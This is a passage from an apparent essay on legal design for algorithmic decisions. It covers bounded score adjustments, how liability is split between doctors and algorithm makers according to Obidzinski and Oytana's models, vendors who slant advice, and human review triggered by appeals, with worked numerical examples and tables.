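A law could let staff change an algorithm's score by only a few points. This might preserve most of their willingness to use the algorithm while doing less harm to accuracy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, and that the size of the change allowed hardly mattered. The limit would also stop staff from correcting the worst errors, but in Sele and Chugunova's experiment people tended to leave those errors alone. Yes-or-no decisions have no obvious equivalent of a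 small adjustment.

### Making the right party pay

The law can make the user of an algorithm pay for mistakes and let her decide how much checking is worthwhile, instead of ordering her to check. Obidzinski and Oytana study how to divide liability between the user and the algorithm's maker in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022) and the 2025 paper.

In their model, the maker chooses how accurate to make the algorithm and what to charge for it. A user, such as a doctor, decides whether to buy it. The algorithm predicts whether a patient has a disease, and the doctor can make an effort to judge whether treatment would benefit this patient. A wrong decision harms the patient, a third party who can do nothing to prevent it. Courts can't observe the doctor's effort, so the law can't simply punish her for failing to make it.

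They find that if the doctor knows how accurate the algorithm is, she should bear all the liability. This gives her the right incentive to make an effort, since she saves the full cost of every harm she prevents. It also gives the maker the right incentive to improve the algorithm, although the maker pays no damages. A more accurate algorithm lowers the damages the doctor expects to pay, so she will pay more for it, and the increase exactly equals the cost of the harm it prevents.

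In a simplified example, a basic program recommends the wrong treatment 20% of the time. Its maker could build a better one that is wrong 10% of the time for another 3 units per patient. Each wrong treatment does 100 units of harm. With 1.5 units of effort, the doctor can check whether the treatment suits the patient, which prevents half of the wrong treatments.

If she pays for all the harm and knows the error rates, she checks every patient. The better program then reduces the harm from 10 units per patient to 5, so she will pay 5 units more for it. It costs 3 units to build, so the maker builds it.

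Suppose the doctor believes that both programs are wrong only half as often as they really are. She still finds checking worthwhile, but thinks the better program would save her only 2.5 units. The maker can't recover the 3 extra units the better program costs, so it sells the basic one. If 30% of the liability moves to the maker, the doctor will pay 1.75 units more for the better program (70% of 2.5), and the maker will save 1.5 units in damages (30% of the true 5). The total of 3.25 units is enough to cover the maker's extra cost.

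| What the doctor believes | Her share of the liability | Program sold | Does she check? | Total cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true error rates | 100% | Better | Yes | 9.5 |
| Half the true error rates | 100% | Basic | Yes | 11.5 |
| Half the true error rates | 70% | Better | Yes | 9.5 |
| Half the true error rates | 50% | Basic | Yes | 11.5 |
| Half the true error rates | 0% | Better | No | 13.0 |

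(The total is the harm plus the cost of checking and of building the better program.)

The outcome is worst in the last row, where the doctor pays for nothing and so doesn't check. The 2022 paper gives this as the reason why full liability for the maker may not be optimal either. At 50%, the doctor would check the basic program's recommendations but not those of the better program, which seem to her too reliable to be worth the effort. The maker, who pays for half of the harm, therefore does better by selling the basic program, because the doctor will check its recommendations.

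Obidzinski and Oytana allow for this in the 2025 paper, where the doctor chooses how much effort to put into checking, not just whether to check. Giving the maker a larger share of the liability directly reduces her effort, and may raise or lower the algorithm's accuracy. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how her beliefs respond to improvements in the algorithm. If she thinks each improvement is bigger than it is, she pays too much for accuracy, which leads the maker to spend too much on it. Giving the maker part of the liability then lowers accuracy towards the right level, and the doctor checks a less accurate algorithm more carefully.

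A lawmaker would therefore have to know whether users trust each tool too much or too little. The testers who approved dangerous commands from a coding agent trusted it too much, while the radiologists who read chest X-rays trusted the AI too little. Obidzinski and Oytana expect full liability to make users like the radiologists put in too much effort.

The 2022 paper argues for a negligence rule, under which the maker pays if its algorithm falls below a required level of accuracy and the user pays otherwise. In the example, a law that made the better program the minimum would lead the maker to sell it and the doctor to check, for a total of 9.5. The 2025 paper cautions that a court may not know the right level or be able to verify that the maker reached it, and that makers may misjudge what the court will demand. A minimum also doesn't stop a maker from spending too much on accuracy.

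European law has moved only partway towards either solution. The EU revised its product liability directive in October 2024 to cover software, but a proposed AI liability directive was withdrawn in February 2025, as Obidzinski and Oytana note.

### When the maker also chooses the advice

In Yang's model of slanted advice, described earlier, moving liability towards the decision maker reduces the distortions. Obidzinski and Oytana would sometimes move it away from the decision maker. The two results are compatible because the provider makes a different choice in each model. Yang's provider already has a calibrated score and chooses how much of it to reveal. Obidzinski and Oytana's provider chooses how good the prediction will be, and the user sees that prediction unaltered. A lawmaker who read only Obidzinski and Oytana's papers would therefore miss the possibility that an accurate program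 gives misleading advice.

The price the vendor can charge matters just as much. In the invented example of the bank payments, the vendor used two misleading labels instead of exact scores, which reduced its own loss from 40 to 20 but raised the clerk's from 80 to 200. If the bank bore the clerk's losses and understood both offers, it would pay up to 120 more for the exact scores, while supplying them would increase the vendor's loss by only 20. A vendor that could charge an extra amount between 20 and 120 would sell the exact scores without any change in the law.

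This remedy fails if the bank can't tell what it is buying. The hotel managers never saw how the software company calculated its recommendations, so the company couldn't have charged them extra for unslanted ones. A buyer who trusts slanted labels won't pay for better ones either, because she thinks she already has them. In such cases the provider has to bear some of the liability for both kinds of error.

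The models also differ in what the person can find out. Yang's decision maker reviews the question that the score is about, whereas the doctor in Obidzinski and Oytana's model investigates something the algorithm doesn't predict, so she can't count the same evidence twice. She also never treats a patient when the algorithm advises against it, a rule adopted partly to keep the model tractable. Her effort can therefore prevent a wrong treatment, but the model leaves out the possibility that a reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation not to treat.

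### A person only on appeal

Lawmakers who doubt that people can check every decision could let the algorithm decide and bring in a person only when somebody appeals. Article 22 already permits this for contracts and consent, and a law could extend it to benefit claims and other public decisions. Reviewers would have fewer cases and a specific objection to examine in each, instead of many recommendations to approve.

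Appeals can also direct review to the right cases, because claimants often know whether they are entitled to the money. The algorithm in the earlier example gave half of all claims a 0.15 probability of being ineligible and the other half 0.85, and the caseworker who saw those scores reviewed none of the claims. Of 1,000 claims, the algorithm pays 500, of which 75 are ineligible, and refuses 500, of which 75 are eligible.

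Suppose appeals come from 40 of the 75 claimants whom the algorithm wrongly refused and 60 of the 425 it rightly refused. The probability that a claimant is ineligible falls from 0.85 among everyone refused to 0.6 among these 100 who appeal, which is back inside the caseworker's review region. Her reviews are right 95% of the time, so she corrects 38 of the 40 wrongful refusals and mistakenly reverses 3 of the 60 correct ones.

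| Arrangement | Reviews | Wrongful payments | Wrongful refusals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Review on appeal | 100 | 78 | 37 | 115 |
| Review of every claim | 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Each review on appeal removes 0.35 errors on average, compared with 0.10 when the reviewer checks every decision. But more than two thirds of the errors that remain are payments to people who weren't entitled to them, and the recipients have no reason to appeal. Neither does a borrower who gets a loan he can't repay or a defendant whom a court wrongly releases. The people these errors harm, such as the victim of a later crime, usually aren't parties to the decision and can't appeal it.

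For some decisions, any check has to happen before they take effect, because the people harmed may not find out in time or may be unable to undo the harm. A woman whose scan the AI wrongly clears has no reason to ask for a second reading. A defendant may spend weeks in jail before anyone hears his appeal, and a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

Some of the 35 eligible claimants who never appealed may have assumed the computer was right. Others may have lacked the time or language skills to appeal, or the money to wait for a decision. If the algorithm is least accurate for the people least able to appeal, the office won't see this in its overall accuracy figure or in the appeals it receives, since those come from everyone else.

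It could find out by also reviewing a random sample of uncontested cases. In this example, about 15 of every 100 payments and about 9 of every 100 refusals in that sample would be wrong.
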